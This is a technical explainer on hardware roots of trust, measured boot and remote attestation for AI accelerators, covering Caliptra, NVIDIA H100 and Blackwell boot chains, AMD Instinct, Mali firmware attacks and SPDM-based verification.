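The first four registers cover Caliptra itself. Registers 0 and 2 describe what is running now, because Caliptra clears them and starts again whenever it loads new firmware. Registers 1 and 3 are cumulative. Each update extends them, and Caliptra clears them only on a cold reset.

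After a cold reset, registers 2 and 3 hold the same value. If they differ, the chip has updated its firmware since the reset. The ROM extends register 1 with the FMC's hash at every update, so its value changes even though the FMC stays the same.

A verifier can get all 32 registers at once. Caliptra hashes their values together with a number the verifier chooses and signs the result with the AliasFMC key. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's internal log lists the measurements Caliptra makes itself but leaves out those that the rest of the chip adds to registers 4 to 30, so operators need the chip's firmware to keep its own log of these.

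### Updating without a restart

Restarting a server with eight GPUs interrupts everything running on it, so operators prefer to apply security fixes while the machine works. CHIPS Alliance calls this a hitless update. For Caliptra's own firmware it goes as follows:

1. The chip puts the new firmware in the mailbox with a load command.
2. Caliptra's running firmware locks the mailbox and triggers an update reset. This restarts the processor but leaves Caliptra's memory and registers as they are.
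3. The ROM runs its usual checks. It also rejects the image if the FMC, the owner's keys or the choice of vendor key differs from the one at the last cold reset.
4. If the image passes, the ROM loads the new runtime firmware. If not, it starts the old firmware again.
5. The FMC hashes the new runtime firmware, extends registers 2 and 3, derives a new CDI and key, and starts the firmware.

The FMC has to stay the same because a new one would need a new certificate signed with the LDevID key, and the ROM has erased that key by then. If the key were still available, an attacker who took over Caliptra later could use it to certify their own FMC. Fixing a bug in the FMC therefore requires a cold reset.

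The third step also uses the SVN. The ROM stores the lowest SVN that has run since the last cold reset, and firmware gets only the version-specific keys up to that number. If a chip starts with SVN 4 and then updates to SVN 5, the new firmware can't use the SVN 5 key until the next cold reset, because an attacker might have used a flaw in the older version to plant something in memory that the newer version would inherit.

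In subsystem mode, the MCU can update its own firmware in a similar way. It puts the new image in a staging area, where Caliptra hashes it and checks it against the manifest. After a command to activate the image, Caliptra stops the MCU, copies the image into the MCU's memory and sets the execute bit again. At boot, by contrast, Caliptra hashes the copy that will run. The update steps that CHIPS Alliance lists don't include a second hash after the copying, so the manufacturer has to make sure that nothing can alter the staging area between the hash and the copy.

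### A device that ran a flawed version

Suppose Caliptra's runtime firmware has three versions, A, B and C, and only B has a serious flaw. One chip updated from A directly to C, while another went from A to B and then to C, and neither has restarted since it started with A. A verifier that looked only at the first and latest versions would find no difference between the chips, but an attacker may have exploited the second one while it was running B.

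The cumulative register distinguishes them. The toy hash from the discussion of measured boot, new = (3 × old + measurement) mod 101, shows how. In this example, the measurements are 20 for A, 31 for B and 12 for C. The example omits the manifest, which the FMC also measures.

| | A, then C | A, then B, then C |
|---|---|---|
| Register 2 (current) | 12 | 12 |
| Register 3 (cumulative) | 3 × 20 + 12 = 72 | 3 × 91 + 12 = 285, which leaves 83 |

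In the second column, 91 is the value after B, from 3 × 20 + 31.

CHIPS Alliance works through the evidence that a verifier would receive from the second chip. After confirming that the LDevID key belongs to a genuine Caliptra chip, the verifier reads the rest in this order:

| Evidence | Who signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| AliasFMC certificate | The ROM, with the LDevID key | The FMC is a good version, so the verifier can rely on its measurements |
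| AliasRT certificate | The FMC, with the AliasFMC key | Version C is running now |
| Leaf certificate | Version C, with the AliasRT key | Register 3 holds 83 |
| Log | Nobody | The measurements were 20, 31 and 12 |

The verifier replays the log and gets 83, which matches the leaf certificate, so it can trust the log. The second entry, 31, is B's hash. If the operator tried to hide B by sending a log of 20 and 12, the replay would give 72 and the verifier would reject the log.

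The verifier has to check the AliasRT certificate before the leaf certificate because the running firmware reads register 3 and signs the result. If B were still running, it could report any value, but the AliasRT certificate would contain B's hash, and the verifier would stop there. As far as anyone knows, version C reads the register correctly, so the verifier can use its report.

B couldn't remove its own measurement while it was running either. The FMC had extended register 3 with B's hash before B's first instruction ran, and B could not set the register back to an earlier value. Extending it further would only have added another measurement, which would need a matching entry in the log. B also couldn't interfere with the checking or measuring of version C, because the ROM checked C and the FMC measured it without using any of B's code.

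CHIPS Alliance warns that B could also have maliciously changed the measurements of the chip's other components, which Caliptra's runtime firmware keeps in ordinary memory that survives an update. Version C checks that the contents of this memory are well formed and match register 3, but these checks can't detect whether B replaced one plausible hash with another. A verifier that finds B in the log therefore can't rely on the chip's reported measurements of its other firmware. The simplest remedy is to require a cold reset, after which the chip measures everything again.

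Caliptra doesn't keep its internal log through an update, so the chip's firmware has to save a copy beforehand. Without a copy, the verifier could still calculate the result for each likely sequence of versions until one matched the value of register 3. This is easy with three versions but soon becomes impractical with many versions and updates.

The trace also lasts only until the next cold reset, which clears all the registers. This is usually fine, because the reset also clears whatever B left in memory. But it doesn't undo anything B did outside the chip, such as sending a customer's data to an attacker, so an operator who may need to investigate later should collect the evidence before a cold reset.

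### The history of other components

Caliptra can keep the same kind of history for other parts of the chip, which may restart or update independently. A component may restart many times without changing its firmware, so logging every restart would be tedious. Instead, Caliptra keeps a counter for each component and increments it at every restart or update. The log needs an entry only when the firmware changes.

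In CHIPS Alliance's example, a component boots firmware A with the counter at 0 and restarts once, which brings the counter to 1. It then updates to firmware B, which brings the counter to 2, and restarts twice more, which brings it to 4. The log has two entries, A at 0 and B at 2. From these and the final count, the verifier can work out that the component loaded A, A, B, B and B, and calculate the cumulative value this sequence should produce.

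### Sealed secrets after a reboot

Recording the whole update path complicates sealing secrets, that is, storing them so that a machine can recover them only in a particular state. Caliptra doesn't seal secrets itself, but a TPM can hold one, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and release it only if Caliptra lets the host use a particular leaf key. Caliptra derives leaf keys from its cumulative measurements, so a different update history gives a different key.

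CHIPS Alliance describes a CPU that boots with version A of its microcode, the lowest-level code in the processor, and then updates to B and C without restarting. Its leaf key depends on the path A, B, C. Each update also went into permanent storage, so at the next cold reset the CPU starts directly with C. The microcode is the same as before the reset, but the path is now just C, so Caliptra derives a different leaf key and the TPM won't release the secret.

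The host can solve this by resealing the secret before the restart. Caliptra can simulate the path the machine will have after the restart and calculate the public half of the leaf key it will then use. The host gives this public key to the TPM as the new condition for releasing the secret. After the restart, Caliptra derives the matching private key, and the machine can recover the secret as usual.

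The simulation can't predict keys for a different version of Caliptra's own firmware, because each version has its own CDI and can't calculate another's. If a new version is waiting in storage, the operator has to install it as a hitless update before running the simulation.

If a machine suddenly loses power after updating its microcode but before resealing its secrets, it will restart with a leaf key that the TPM doesn't accept. Operators therefore have to prepare for the next restart soon after each update, or keep another copy of the secrets elsewhere.

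## Boot chains in NVIDIA GPUs and other accelerators

Unlike the Caliptra project, NVIDIA keeps most of its firmware closed. Outsiders who want to know how an H100 boots have to work it out from patents, talks, forum posts and the driver's source code, as Gu and colleagues did.

NVIDIA added firmware protections gradually. According to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), the V100 used the AES cipher to authenticate its startup firmware, and the T4 also encrypted the firmware to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. Ampere-generation servers added an external chip that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the firmware. Hopper, the H100's generation, added confidential computing.

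An attacker who obtained the AES key used to check firmware could also use it to authenticate a forgery. The H100 avoids this problem for firmware it receives from the driver by checking a public-key signature.

### The processors that start an H100

An H100 starts its security processors one after another. In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an answer that Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer lists the order as an external root of trust (if the board has one), the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP), and then SEC2. The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are small RISC-V processors on the H100.

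**The external root of trust** starts first. It controls the board's flash memory, including updates, and authenticates the FSP's firmware before loading it. It can also attest to its own state and the flash contents without going through the host's operating system.

The engineer considers this external chip the real root because it starts everything else, while the Linux kernel documentation calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the external chip and the FSP's boot ROM each check the FSP's firmware.

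The FSP checks the first firmware image that the driver supplies. It also lets software read and change the GPU's settings without a firmware update. The Linux kernel documentation lists confidential-computing mode, memory error correction and the NVLink configuration among these settings. Each has an active value for the current boot and a stored value that applies from the next boot.

The GSP initialises the GPU and then manages its resources. It takes commands only from the kernel driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs with the operating system's privileges. In confidential mode, the GSP and the driver negotiate a master secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect traffic between the CPU and GPU. Of these, 32 protect bulk copies of data, and the rest protect commands, fault reports and smaller transfers.

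As far as Gu and colleagues can tell, SEC2 sets up the protected region of GPU memory and switches the GPU into confidential mode. It also verifies or decrypts data and commands from a confidential virtual machine, and erases protected memory when the driver frees it.

SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt, so its signals to the driver travel through unprotected memory. A malicious host could tamper with the signal that an erasure has finished. The erase commands are safer because the driver signs them and SEC2 checks the signatures.

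Public accounts differ on which processor signs the GPU's measurements. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA talk that assigned attestation to the FSP and patents that assign it to SEC2. The engineer answered that a partition of the GSP's firmware does the signing. Gu and colleagues think moving duties between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, because customers have to trust both.

Whether SEC2 or the GSP holds the signing key may matter to someone looking for bugs, although it doesn't matter to a customer deciding whether to trust the GPU as a whole. SEC2 accepts work from ordinary user-level software as well as from the kernel driver, whereas the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver. If SEC2 holds the key, more software can reach the processor that holds it.

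### Firmware that arrives with the driver

The driver supplies part of the H100's firmware at each start. For confidential setups, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies that the driver runs only inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, and that the host has no NVIDIA driver while the GPU is assigned to that machine. The firmware files are therefore part of the customer's disk image.

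There are two images. The GSP's first mutable code (FMC) is a small loader, and the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM) is the main firmware that runs the GPU. (The Linux kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", but it describes the same loader.) Once the FSP is ready, the handover takes five steps:

1. The driver extracts both images and places them in unprotected system memory. It also calculates how much of the GPU's memory the firmware will need and writes the sizes into a data structure.
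2. The driver builds a message for the FSP. It contains the address of the FMC, the FMC's hash, a public key and a signature, along with the address of the GSP's startup settings.
3. The FSP copies the FMC into the GPU, verifies its signature and lets it run. If the check fails, the FSP returns an error to the driver.
4. The FMC reads the sizes from the first step, reserves GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it and checks that NVIDIA signed it and nobody has changed it.
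5. The FMC points the GSP at the first instruction of GSP-RM. Once GSP-RM is running, it opens an encrypted command channel to the driver.

The host's operator can alter the images while they sit in unprotected memory. This doesn't help an attacker much, because the FSP and the FMC each make a copy and then check that copy. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that hardware prevents anyone from changing loaded firmware until the next reset.

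NVIDIA's signature can't cover the sizes in the first step because the driver calculates them at run time. The FMC therefore has to treat them as untrusted input. If it mishandles an extremely large or small value, the protection the signature provides could be undone.

Supplying firmware this way makes updates easy, since an administrator only has to install a new driver. But it also means that two H100s with identical flash contents may run different firmware, and one H100's firmware may change from one day to the next, so measuring the flash alone wouldn't be enough. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its fuses, the firmware from flash and the firmware from the driver, but not of the kernel driver itself. The person who asked the question had loaded a modified kernel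 driver, and the check still passed.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor the Linux kernel documentation describes a version counter for the driver-supplied images. If the GPU has none, a customer would have to use the measurements to detect a rollback.

On Ampere, the previous generation, the boot chain started in SEC2's boot ROM, continued with a loader on SEC2 and ended with GSP-RM. The driver had to extract code from the VBIOS, manage SEC2 and the GSP, and run several stages in the right order. On Hopper, according to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver only sends a single message, and the GPU carries out the rest of the boot process.

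### How much of this is inference

Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and AMD processors that support confidential virtual machines. The server's software didn't yet support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they studied a single GPU assigned to a virtual machine. They ran two guest systems, one with driver version 550.54.15 and the other with 570.86.15.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so the team could add logging and follow each call to the GPU's processors. For closed software, such as the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside applications, they substituted modified libraries and recorded what passed through them. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which give more technical detail than its white papers but have claims broad enough to cover many possible designs.

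This method works well for the first two steps of the handover, which take place in the driver. The other three take place inside the GPU, where the team could see only the inputs and outputs. The Linux kernel documentation gives the same order for those steps, which makes the reconstruction more credible. The team could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2, so its only source for that was the forum answer.

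Gu and colleagues don't report testing whether the GPU rejects an altered firmware image. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", but that is the manufacturer's own assurance. An outsider could easily test part of this claim by changing one byte of the FMC and restarting the GPU. Testing the checks on the FSP's own firmware would be harder, because the external root of trust controls the flash.

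### What changes with Blackwell

Gu and colleagues conclude from the driver's code that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, through a process much like the FSP's. They think NVIDIA is probably moving the early security work into SEC2.

The Linux kernel documentation describes a single FSP-led boot sequence for both Hopper and Blackwell, with "no SEC2 involvement". The two accounts are compatible if NVIDIA uses different boot sequences on different Blackwell chips. A user's bug report on NVIDIA's forum, *DGX Spark GB10*, weakly supports this. Its title includes a "SEC2 secure-boot timeout" on the GB10, a small Blackwell chip for desktop machines. However, one error message doesn't establish the boot order, and NVIDIA's white paper doesn't settle the question.

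Blackwell also changes how the GPU can exchange data with a confidential virtual machine. An H100 and the virtual machine exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer. For Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a direct connection with encryption built into the PCIe link, which requires support from the CPU and any PCIe switch in between. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for driver version 590 that both generations still used the shared buffer, although Linux had begun to add support for the encrypted link in February 2026.

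### What the host can still read in confidential mode

On an ordinary GPU server, the host can read and write the GPU's control registers through a 16 MB window called BAR0. Many of these registers configure the GPU, so leaving them open would undermine the boot checks. In confidential mode, the GPU uses a firewall that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler to block the host's access to most of this window, except for a few registers needed to manage the GPU.

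NVIDIA doesn't publish a full list of the registers, so Gu and colleagues counted them. They wrote a program that simulates an attacker on the host and reads the whole window four bytes at a time, which takes 4,194,304 reads. They ran it in both modes on an H100.

| What the read returned | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
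| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields with readable values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The firewall also hides the layout of the registers. In ordinary mode, most reads returned an error, so an attacker could map which addresses were in use. In confidential mode, nearly all reads returned zero, so an attacker can't easily tell a blocked register from an empty address.

The remaining 1,042 fields are harder to judge because public documents don't explain them. They may hold nothing more sensitive than a temperature or a model number. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to publish what the fields do and why the host needs them.

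Gu and colleagues also identified one value that the host can see through BAR0, a pointer that moves whenever a program on the GPU causes a memory fault. The host can't read the fault report, which the GSP encrypts, but it can learn that a fault occurred. They rate this risk as low because faults are rare. Other open fields may or may not leak similar hints about activity.

The scan tested only reads. A register that returns zero might still accept a write, which could do more damage than a read if it changed a setting. Testing writes would be riskier, since writing arbitrary values to unknown registers can crash the GPU.

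### NVIDIA's newest generation

On its Vera Rubin platform page, NVIDIA advertises third-generation confidential computing for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, across a full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, it promises hardware-rooted attestation for Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper. Neither page names the processors that check a Rubin GPU's firmware or gives their order, so assuming that Rubin keeps the H100's boot sequence would be a guess.

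NVIDIA gives more detail about the chips around the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the NVLink 6 switch chip and the ConnectX-9 network card can both return signed measurements, and the root of trust may be inside or outside the device.

The best-documented arrangement is one generation older. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the switch tray of a GB200 rack, which uses Blackwell GPUs. The tray's management controller, programmable logic, CPU startup firmware and NVSwitch chips all have external roots of trust. Each protected component has two flash stores for its firmware image. Its root of trust measures both, so an attacker can't hide altered code in the spare copy and wait for the component to switch to it. It also measures the two internal regions that hold the root of trust's own firmware. A TPM separately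 measures the bootloaders of the tray's operating system and some of its startup settings.

A rack has many such chains, each ending in its own signed record. In June 2026, NVIDIA gave a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, on combining these records. According to the abstract, attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system is a challenge.

### AMD Instinct

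AMD's Instinct GPUs are the main alternative to NVIDIA's in large AI data centres. AMD's release notes list the firmware in these products but don't explain how the hardware verifies it.

*AMD Instinct MI300X Firmware Changes* (AMD, May 2026) lists the parts of one firmware bundle, including an image for the GPUs and code for a management controller, two programmable logic chips, signal repeaters and voltage regulators. A root of trust has a separate entry with its own version numbers.

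The equivalent notes for the newer MI355X, from AMD (2025), list fields for a "security version" and a signing key for one component, both set to 0. The names suggest a rollback counter and a choice of keys, like those in Caliptra, but the notes don't define the fields.

The MI355X notes also describe servers that reported the certificates for an external root of trust as invalid. The default system date on those servers was earlier than the date the certificates became valid, and correcting it fixed the problem. A genuine root of trust can therefore fail a check because a clock elsewhere in the server is wrong.

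Another set of firmware notes from AMD describes a bug in which the management controller blocked a firmware downgrade without recording an event. AMD fixed this by adding a warning message. This is fairly good evidence that at least some AMD systems refuse older firmware, but it doesn't establish whether the refusal depends on a fuse or on a software rule, which an attacker might be able to change.

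Inside the GPU, AMD uses a Platform Security Processor (PSP). Phoronix's *PSP 14.0 & Other New AMD Graphics IP Enablement Continues For Linux*, an article about AMD's Radeon graphics cards, describes it as the block that validates firmware. A comment in AMD's Linux driver, in a copy of the code hosted by OpenBMC, gives the order in which the driver loads firmware on Instinct chips since the MI100:

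1. a database of keys
2. the PSP's system driver and trusted operating system
3. power-management firmware
4. firmware for the GPU's other processors, after the driver has set up a reserved memory region
5. small trusted programs for particular features, such as the links between GPUs

AMD GPUs thus also receive firmware from the driver at startup. Loading the keys first makes sense if the PSP uses them to check everything loaded later, but the comment describes only the loading order, not the checks.

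In a July brochure, AMD (2026) advertises "device-level DICE identity and attestation" for the MI455X, its newest Instinct GPU for large AI systems. If AMD follows the DICE standard, the GPU must hash at least its first firmware stage. The brochure doesn't list what else the GPU measures, and AMD's product page for the MI400 series doesn't mention firmware verification.

AMD's *SPDM Attestation* gives this kind of detail for another product, the Alveo MA35D video processing card. It describes individual measurements, including one that joins the version numbers of three firmware components, and explains how AMD generates the file of reference values to compare them with. A buyer of an Instinct GPU would need the same kind of information about it to judge a signed record from that GPU.

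### Mali GPUs and unsigned firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, resemble the H100 in that the operating system's driver supplies firmware from disk at startup. In a Mali GPU, this firmware runs on a microcontroller that schedules work and manages access to memory. But according to *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), the microcontroller runs any firmware it receives without checking a signature.

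MOLE, an attack another team published in 2025, exploits this. The attacker takes over the operating system's kernel, then replaces the firmware file and waits for the GPU to load it. The malicious firmware can copy data out of protected GPU memory at more than 40 MB per second, so copying a 4 GB model would take less than two minutes. It can also alter an AI model's results, such as how it classifies an image, while the device appears to work normally.

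Several research designs protect a Mali GPU's memory from a compromised kernel, but they don't stop MOLE because they restrict the kernel and trust the microcontroller. On an H100, a compromised kernel could replace the firmware file just as easily, but the FSP would reject the forged firmware.

Hasan's proposal, FAARM, adds the missing check without changing the GPU. It uses the secure monitor, a small program on Arm processors that has more privileges than the kernel. The driver passes the monitor a package containing the firmware, a version number and the vendor's signature. The monitor hashes the firmware, checks the signature with a stored public key and compares the version with the last one it accepted. If both checks pass, it writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory against changes.

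In Hasan's tests, altered and outdated firmware loaded in all 50 attempts per scenario without FAARM and in none with it. Checking the firmware took 1.34 milliseconds on average and locking the memory took 0.22 milliseconds, a total of 1.56 milliseconds. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU startup time of more than 100 milliseconds and puts the overhead below 2%.

These figures come from an emulation in Google Colab, an online programming service, not from a Mali GPU. Ordinary files stood in for secure storage, and a program simulated the secure monitor. The tests are decent evidence that the logic rejects bad packages, but weak evidence about speed on a phone's processor, and they don't establish that a real Mali GPU can lock the memory in question. Hasan acknowledges that the design still needs testing on hardware and that software locking alone can't fully prevent tampering during a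 power cycle.

The published procedure also has a problem that a real implementation would need to fix. It accepts firmware only if the version number is higher than the last accepted one. Since the GPU needs its firmware at every start, the second start with the same release would fail. Caliptra avoids this by rejecting only versions below its counter.

The other problem is that FAARM's monitor hashes the firmware before writing it into the microcontroller's memory. If the kernel can still access the original package from another processor core, it could replace the contents between the hash and the write. Copying the package into protected memory before hashing it, as the FSP does on the H100, would prevent this.

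FAARM also provides secure boot without measured boot. Hasan treats remote attestation as optional and leaves it to future work, so a remote customer could not tell which firmware a particular GPU had accepted, or whether the GPU had performed the check at all.

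## Remote attestation of a single device

Suppose a company keeps the key to an encrypted model on its own server and wants to release the key only to a genuine H100 running firmware that NVIDIA has published. Before sending the key, the company's verifier has to check that the GPU's attestation report is fresh, that a real H100 signed it, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates, and that the firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values.

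### The SPDM exchange

SPDM, the protocol for asking a device these questions, comes from DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers. DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted SPDM. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), version 1.0 introduced measurements and device authentication, and version 1.1 added secure sessions.

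NVIDIA (2025) lists eight requests that its network devices accept under SPDM 1.1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS come first, and settle which protocol version, features and algorithms the two sides will use. RESPOND_IF_READY lets the verifier come back for an answer that the device needed more time to prepare. The other four requests collect the evidence:

| Request | Reply | What the verifier receives | Attack it helps to stop |
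|---|---|---|---|
| GET_DIGESTS | DIGESTS | Hashes of the device's certificate chains, so it can skip a chain it already has | None by itself |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain | Impersonation with a key that the manufacturer never certified |
| CHALLENGE | CHALLENGE_AUTH | A signature that covers the verifier's random number | Impersonation with a copied certificate |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | MEASUREMENTS | Measurements, signed together with a random number | Replay of an old answer, and altered firmware |

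The random number, called a nonce, is 32 bytes long in SPDM, and the verifier picks a new one each time. This prevents an attacker from recording a healthy GPU's answer on Monday, installing vulnerable firmware on Tuesday and passing the check by sending Monday's answer again. Monday's answer contains the old nonce, which the attacker can't change without invalidating the signature.

An impostor who sends a copied certificate chain can't sign the verifier's nonce without the matching private key. Signed measurements also prove possession of the key, so a verifier that requests them can skip the CHALLENGE request.

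SPDM has no message for checking whether a key has been revoked. The verifier has to check with the manufacturer separately, because a device can't be relied on to report that its key was stolen.

On an H100, the verifier gives the nonce to NVIDIA's driver in the customer's virtual machine instead of exchanging SPDM messages with the GPU directly. The driver requests the signed measurements from the GPU and passes them back. Some devices also let a verifier get measurements without going through the operating system. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes commands for fetching certificates and signed measurements through the management controller on a BlueField card, a network card with its own processor.

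### Five certificates and their revocation status

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the check fails unless the H100's certificate chain contains all five certificates. Gu and colleagues list them from the bottom up as the attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root certificates. The provisioner's key signs the device identity certificate, and the device identity key signs the attestation certificate.

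The GPU derives its attestation key partly from its firmware measurements, much as DICE does, and the attestation certificate contains an identifier for that firmware. The verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the report. If an attacker starts an old, flawed release and makes it report the new release's measurements, the certificate will still contain the old release's identifier, which won't match the one in the report.

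The verifier then uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. The response is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". An attacker with a stolen key could replay a "good" response from before the revocation, so an OCSP request can include its own nonce. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits the nonce and doesn't verify the response's signature. This is convenient for a quick test, but an operator who copied the command into a production script would lose both protections.

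NVIDIA's *Releases* dates the H100's revocation service to July 2023. The service covers the GPU's own certificates and those used to sign its reference files. NVIDIA can therefore retire a bad firmware release by revoking the certificate used to sign that release's reference values, and every verifier that checks for revocation will then reject the release.

### Sixty-four records and two reference files

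Once the certificates pass, the verifier checks the report. Gu and colleagues found 64 measurement records in it, each with a hash of one piece of firmware or configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

The verifier uses these version numbers to fetch two Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs) from NVIDIA, one for the firmware that comes with the driver and one for the VBIOS. Keeping them separate saves work because an operator can update either without the other. If NVIDIA supported 20 driver releases and 10 VBIOS releases, it would need 30 files instead of one for each of the 200 combinations.

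Each reference file has a signature and a certificate chain. The verifier supplies its own copy of the root certificate here too, since an attacker who could substitute a reference file could add the hash of their malicious firmware to it. The verifier also checks that the two files don't both cover the same record, because the expected value would then be ambiguous.

It then compares each record with the values the files allow. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU into what NVIDIA calls the READY state and start using it.

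### A reference file for a network card

NVIDIA's GPU reference files use SWID, a format designed to identify installed programs. For network cards, NVIDIA uses CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a newer and more compact format that the IETF is still drafting. A CoRIM contains one or more CoMIDs, modules that list a device's expected values.

A page on the IETF's wiki decodes the file for one firmware release of the ConnectX-7 network card:

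| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | ConnectX-7_28.39.4082 |
| Module name | 15b3102115b3003300-28.39.4082, which combines the card's hardware identifier with the firmware version |
| Vendor | NVIDIA |
| Measurement 1 | The four bytes 00 00 00 01 |
| Measurements 2 to 5 | Four SHA-512 hashes, the first of which begins f8f6ea6f |
| Signer | The web address of a certificate, and that certificate's SHA-256 hash |

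To use the file, a verifier downloads the signer's certificate, compares its hash with the one in the file, and checks the file's signature. It must also check that the certificate chains up to NVIDIA's root for CoRIM files, because a forger could put the address and hash of their own certificate in the file.

The IETF page lists several weaknesses in how NVIDIA wrote this file. The list of measurements gives the vendor but not the product, so software that extracts the list can't identify which card it belongs to. The signer's certificate would be easier to find if the file included it. NVIDIA hadn't documented the first measurement for this card, although the documentation for BlueField-3 suggests that it means "version 1.0.0".

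The ConnectX-8 has much better documentation. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains each of the card's measurements, which include hashes of the firmware and configuration, version numbers and security version numbers (SVNs). One measurement records debug tokens, which unlock debugging features. For each type of token, one bit shows whether it is currently in use and another shows whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. Every bit is clear in the reference value, so an engineer who unlocks the card and locks it again will still cause a mismatch until the next reset.

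The ConnectX-8 also reports the lowest SVN it will accept for each of three pieces of firmware. NVIDIA leaves these minimums out of the reference file, presumably because they can differ between healthy cards. A verifier that only compares measurements with the file will ignore them. An owner who cares about rollback can add a rule, for example that every card must refuse firmware below SVN 5.

NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, which covers external roots of trust in a GB200 rack, warns that firmware updates may change what each index means. A rule for "record 9" could then test something else, so operators should tie their rules to a firmware release.

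### The result token

A verifier can report its result as a token, a signed file that another service can check without repeating the verification. NVIDIA's tokens follow the IETF's Entity Attestation Token standard. An overall token gives the result for the request, and separate statements, called claims, give the details for each device. The overall token includes a hash of each device's claims, so nobody can substitute claims from a GPU with better results.

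NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the fields. Intel (2026), which runs an attestation service of its own, shows them in a sample token for Blackwell GPUs:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | true | The request as a whole passed |
| measres | success | The measurements match the reference files |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match | true | The report contains the verifier's nonce |
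| secboot | true | Secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | disabled | Debug facilities are off |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | 590.48.01 | The driver release |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The VBIOS release |

In the opening example, the company's key server would check the token's signature with NVIDIA's public key and compare the nonce in the token with the one it had sent. It would then apply its own policy to the other fields.

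An old release still passes attestation as long as NVIDIA provides valid reference values for it. A company that doesn't want to rely on NVIDIA to retire vulnerable firmware promptly can use the version fields to enforce its own minimum versions.

The policy also has to handle missing values. In one failed check from 2026, the secure boot and debug fields were both null, a known bug in NVIDIA's software. A rule that accepts a GPU only if "dbgstat" is "disabled" is safer than one that rejects a GPU only if the field is "enabled", because the second rule would let that result through.

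Field names and values can also change. The measurement result is "success" in version 3 of NVIDIA's format, but the remote service's version 1 used "comparison-successful". A policy should therefore check the format version first.

The sample's reference-file certificates expire in October and December 2027, whereas the GPU's own certificate chain is valid until the end of 9999. If the operator never updates this GPU and NVIDIA doesn't reissue the reference files, the GPU will stop passing attestation in October 2027.

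### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

The company can run the verifier itself or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the comparison and returns a signed token.

| | Local check | NVIDIA's service |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | The customer's software | NVIDIA |
| What the user has to trust, besides the GPU and the reference values | The machine that runs the verifier | The service's software and the key that signs its tokens |
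| What has to come from NVIDIA | Reference files and revocation status | The result as well |

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a local comparison that reduces the customer's dependence on NVIDIA but still uses its reference-file and revocation services. A customer can keep copies of the reference files, but a revocation response becomes less useful with age because NVIDIA may have revoked the certificate since it was saved.

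If the local verifier runs in the same virtual machine as the workload, an intruder in that machine can make it report a pass. That risk may be acceptable to a customer who only wants to check a rented GPU from a virtual machine they already trust, but the key server needs better evidence. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives separate commands for collecting and verifying the evidence, so the key server can choose the nonce, receive the evidence as a file and verify it on its own hardware.

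NVIDIA recommends its own attestation service, NRAS, on a page titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The service has an advantage over a verifier inside the workload's own virtual machine, because an intruder there can't forge NVIDIA's signature on a token. The "most secure" label is harder to justify when the alternative is a verifier on a separate machine that the customer controls. The customer already depends on NVIDIA for the chip and the reference values, and using the service adds a dependence on the token-signing key, which a thief could use to issue a passing token for a GPU that doesn't exist.

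NVIDIA runs the service in a secure enclave, an isolated environment that can produce its own attestation evidence. This helps if customers check that evidence, but most will probably check only the token's signature.

Using the service also reduces privacy. NVIDIA collects callers' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs, and says it deletes the data when it no longer needs it. A local check reveals less to NVIDIA, but each revocation request still identifies the certificate being checked.

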